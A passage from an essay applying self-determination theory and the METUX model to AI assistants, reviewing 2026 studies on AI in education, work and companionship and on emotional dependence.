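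Defenders of the theory can say that they never meant the needs only as means to well-being. Peters and colleagues describe satisfying them as inherently rewarding, and theorists such as Tiberius take well-being to be living by one's own values. A designer can use the questionnaires whether the needs are causes or constituents of well-being. But a product that raises need satisfaction and leaves people no happier or healthier has done some good only if the needs are constituents.

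### Six spheres of experience

Peters and colleagues developed the METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) to make the theory useful to designers. It divides a technology's effects into six spheres, because a product can satisfy a need in one sphere and frustrate it in another. The table applies the spheres to an assistant that Ines talks to every Tuesday until midnight.

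| Sphere | What to ask | Ines's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did she take it up willingly? | Yes, because she was lonely in a new city |
| Interface | Does using it feel free and easy? | She picks its voice and tone and has turned off its notifications |
| Task | Does the particular activity satisfy her needs? | She enjoys talking over her day and feels understood |
| Behaviour | Does it help with the wider activity it is meant to support? | She wanted a social life, but she has met nobody |
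| Life | Does it satisfy her needs overall? | She is too tired to go out and does less of what she values |
| Society | How does it affect everyone, including people who don't use it? | The choir is short of an alto, and her neighbours haven't got to know her |

Someone who tested only the first three spheres would conclude that the assistant supports her autonomy very well, because she chose it, controls it and uses it willingly. Yet by her own standards she has lost some control of her life, since she moved to the city hoping to make friends. Peters and colleagues similarly describe a casual game so satisfying to play that it crowds out relationships and leaves people less able to act on their values. They offer separate questionnaires for the different spheres, and in the one about life they ask whether people spend more time on the technology than they feel they should.

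*Wellbeing supportive design* (2021) points out that METUX doesn't give designers specific guidelines. Tests of the model have also concentrated on the easier spheres. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (2021) surveyed 426 students about digital learning tools and found that those who felt autonomous and competent in using the interface also tended to feel so in the task. That supports the model's link between interface and task, but the harder question is whether feeling autonomous and competent in a task carries over to the rest of a person's life.

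Peters and colleagues also say that the needs are "always safe targets for design", because nobody can feel too willing, too capable or too close to others. This may be true of a life as a whole, but it is bad advice for a single product. Ines gets a little relatedness from the assistant, but getting it there leaves her less time to find it elsewhere. The advice is also convenient for companies, because Peters and colleagues expect need satisfaction in the interface to increase engagement, and video game designers have used the same theory to keep people playing.

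### AI at work and in education

Studies suggest that AI often serves the three needs unequally. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reports that students who used AI chatbots felt the most improvement in competence, less in autonomy and the least in relatedness. We would expect this from a tool that gives quick feedback to one person at a time. But these are the students' own impressions, and experiments on AI help with mathematics and coding have shown that a student who feels more competent may have learned little.

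Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, asked why relatedness lags behind. They gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and one with an AI, but the same person tutored them both times. Students rated relatedness higher with the "human", although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, many doubted that an AI could really care about them, and some thought its praise was artificial. Others preferred the "AI" because they were less afraid of asking too many questions. If the difference is real, it must come from what the students believed, since a real person helped them in both sessions. The questionnaire therefore measures whether people feel that someone cares about them, which can differ from whether someone actually does.

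At work, a gain in autonomy can come with a loss of contact. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who got help from AI rather than colleagues felt more autonomous and less indebted. In the paper's own experiment, 248 office and other knowledge workers read scenarios in which they did a task with or without AI. They were less inclined to ask colleagues for help after imagining a task done with AI, especially brainstorming. The effect was weaker if colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, we don't know how much people's actual behaviour would change. Still, someone who can avoid every awkward request may hardly know her colleagues after a year, even though she has more freedom over each task.

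According to *The New Social Image* (2026), people found their jobs less meaningful when the AI was more proactive, meaning that it did more without being asked. They were also less satisfied, but only when the AI was highly competent. Perhaps a proactive AI leaves people with little to do only if it is competent. If so, the problem will grow as AI improves.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors whose job included overseeing an AI that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors reviewed the AI's conversations and commented on its mistakes. They had enough freedom in how they did this work, but they found it repetitive, missed contact with the students and each other, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then altered the software. A filter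 that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a way to share conversations gave them a sense of community. Nothing in the interface convinced them that their comments mattered, because they couldn't see any effect on the AI or the students. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but the reason for this failure is clear, and redesigning the interface would not remove it.

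Average results can hide opposite effects on different people. Mao and Zhou (2026), in *The double-edged mechanism of organizational AI adoption on employee creativity*, surveyed 400 employees in China. Employees at companies that had adopted more AI were more anxious that it would replace them, which was associated with less creativity, but they were also more confident in using it, which was associated with more creativity. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Mao and Zhou explain the results by frustrated and satisfied needs, but they did not measure needs, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

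### Satisfying conversations and the rest of life

In private use, too, people say that chatbots meet their needs. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) finds that people use them to feel less alone, to learn ways to cope with stress and to think through moral and spiritual questions. It also warns that AI makes people feel they are exploring freely while constraining the conditions in which they explore. A woman who works out her views on forgiveness with a chatbot may endorse every conclusion she reaches without noticing which considerations the chatbot never raised.

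Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, give the best reason to doubt that need satisfaction while using a product is a good sign. They surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions. People who said that they could express themselves freely, felt accepted and felt capable in these conversations were more likely to report signs of problematic dependence, such as failing to cut down, becoming irritable without the companion and putting it ahead of real people. Self-determination theory is usually read as predicting that high need satisfaction goes with health, but in this survey it went with a loss of control.

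This has several possible explanations. Satisfying conversations may make people dependent, or dependent people may describe their conversations more warmly. The two questionnaires also overlap, since one counted feeling really understood by the companion as a sign of dependence. Answers about the three needs were so closely correlated that they may reflect a general liking for the companion. Liu and colleagues accept that a survey at one moment can't settle the matter, and say that a proper test would require following people over time and measuring how well they satisfy their needs offline.

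Designers can't fix this by adding supportive language alone. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes a chatbot that helped couples talk to each other, in some cases with prompts written to support the three needs. The prompts made no difference to need satisfaction, but the couples already averaged 5.76 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

A product can also restrict autonomy in its interface while increasing it in a person's life. Suppose Ines sets her assistant to stop talking at ten on Tuesdays. At five past ten she wants to continue and can't, so if surveyed then, she would rate the interface low on freedom. But she chose the limit because she wants to be awake enough for choir, and if she still agrees with that choice the next morning, the refusal was part of living as she had decided to. If the company had set the same limit without asking her, the interface would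 feel the same at five past ten. She might still sleep better, but she would have some reason to complain.
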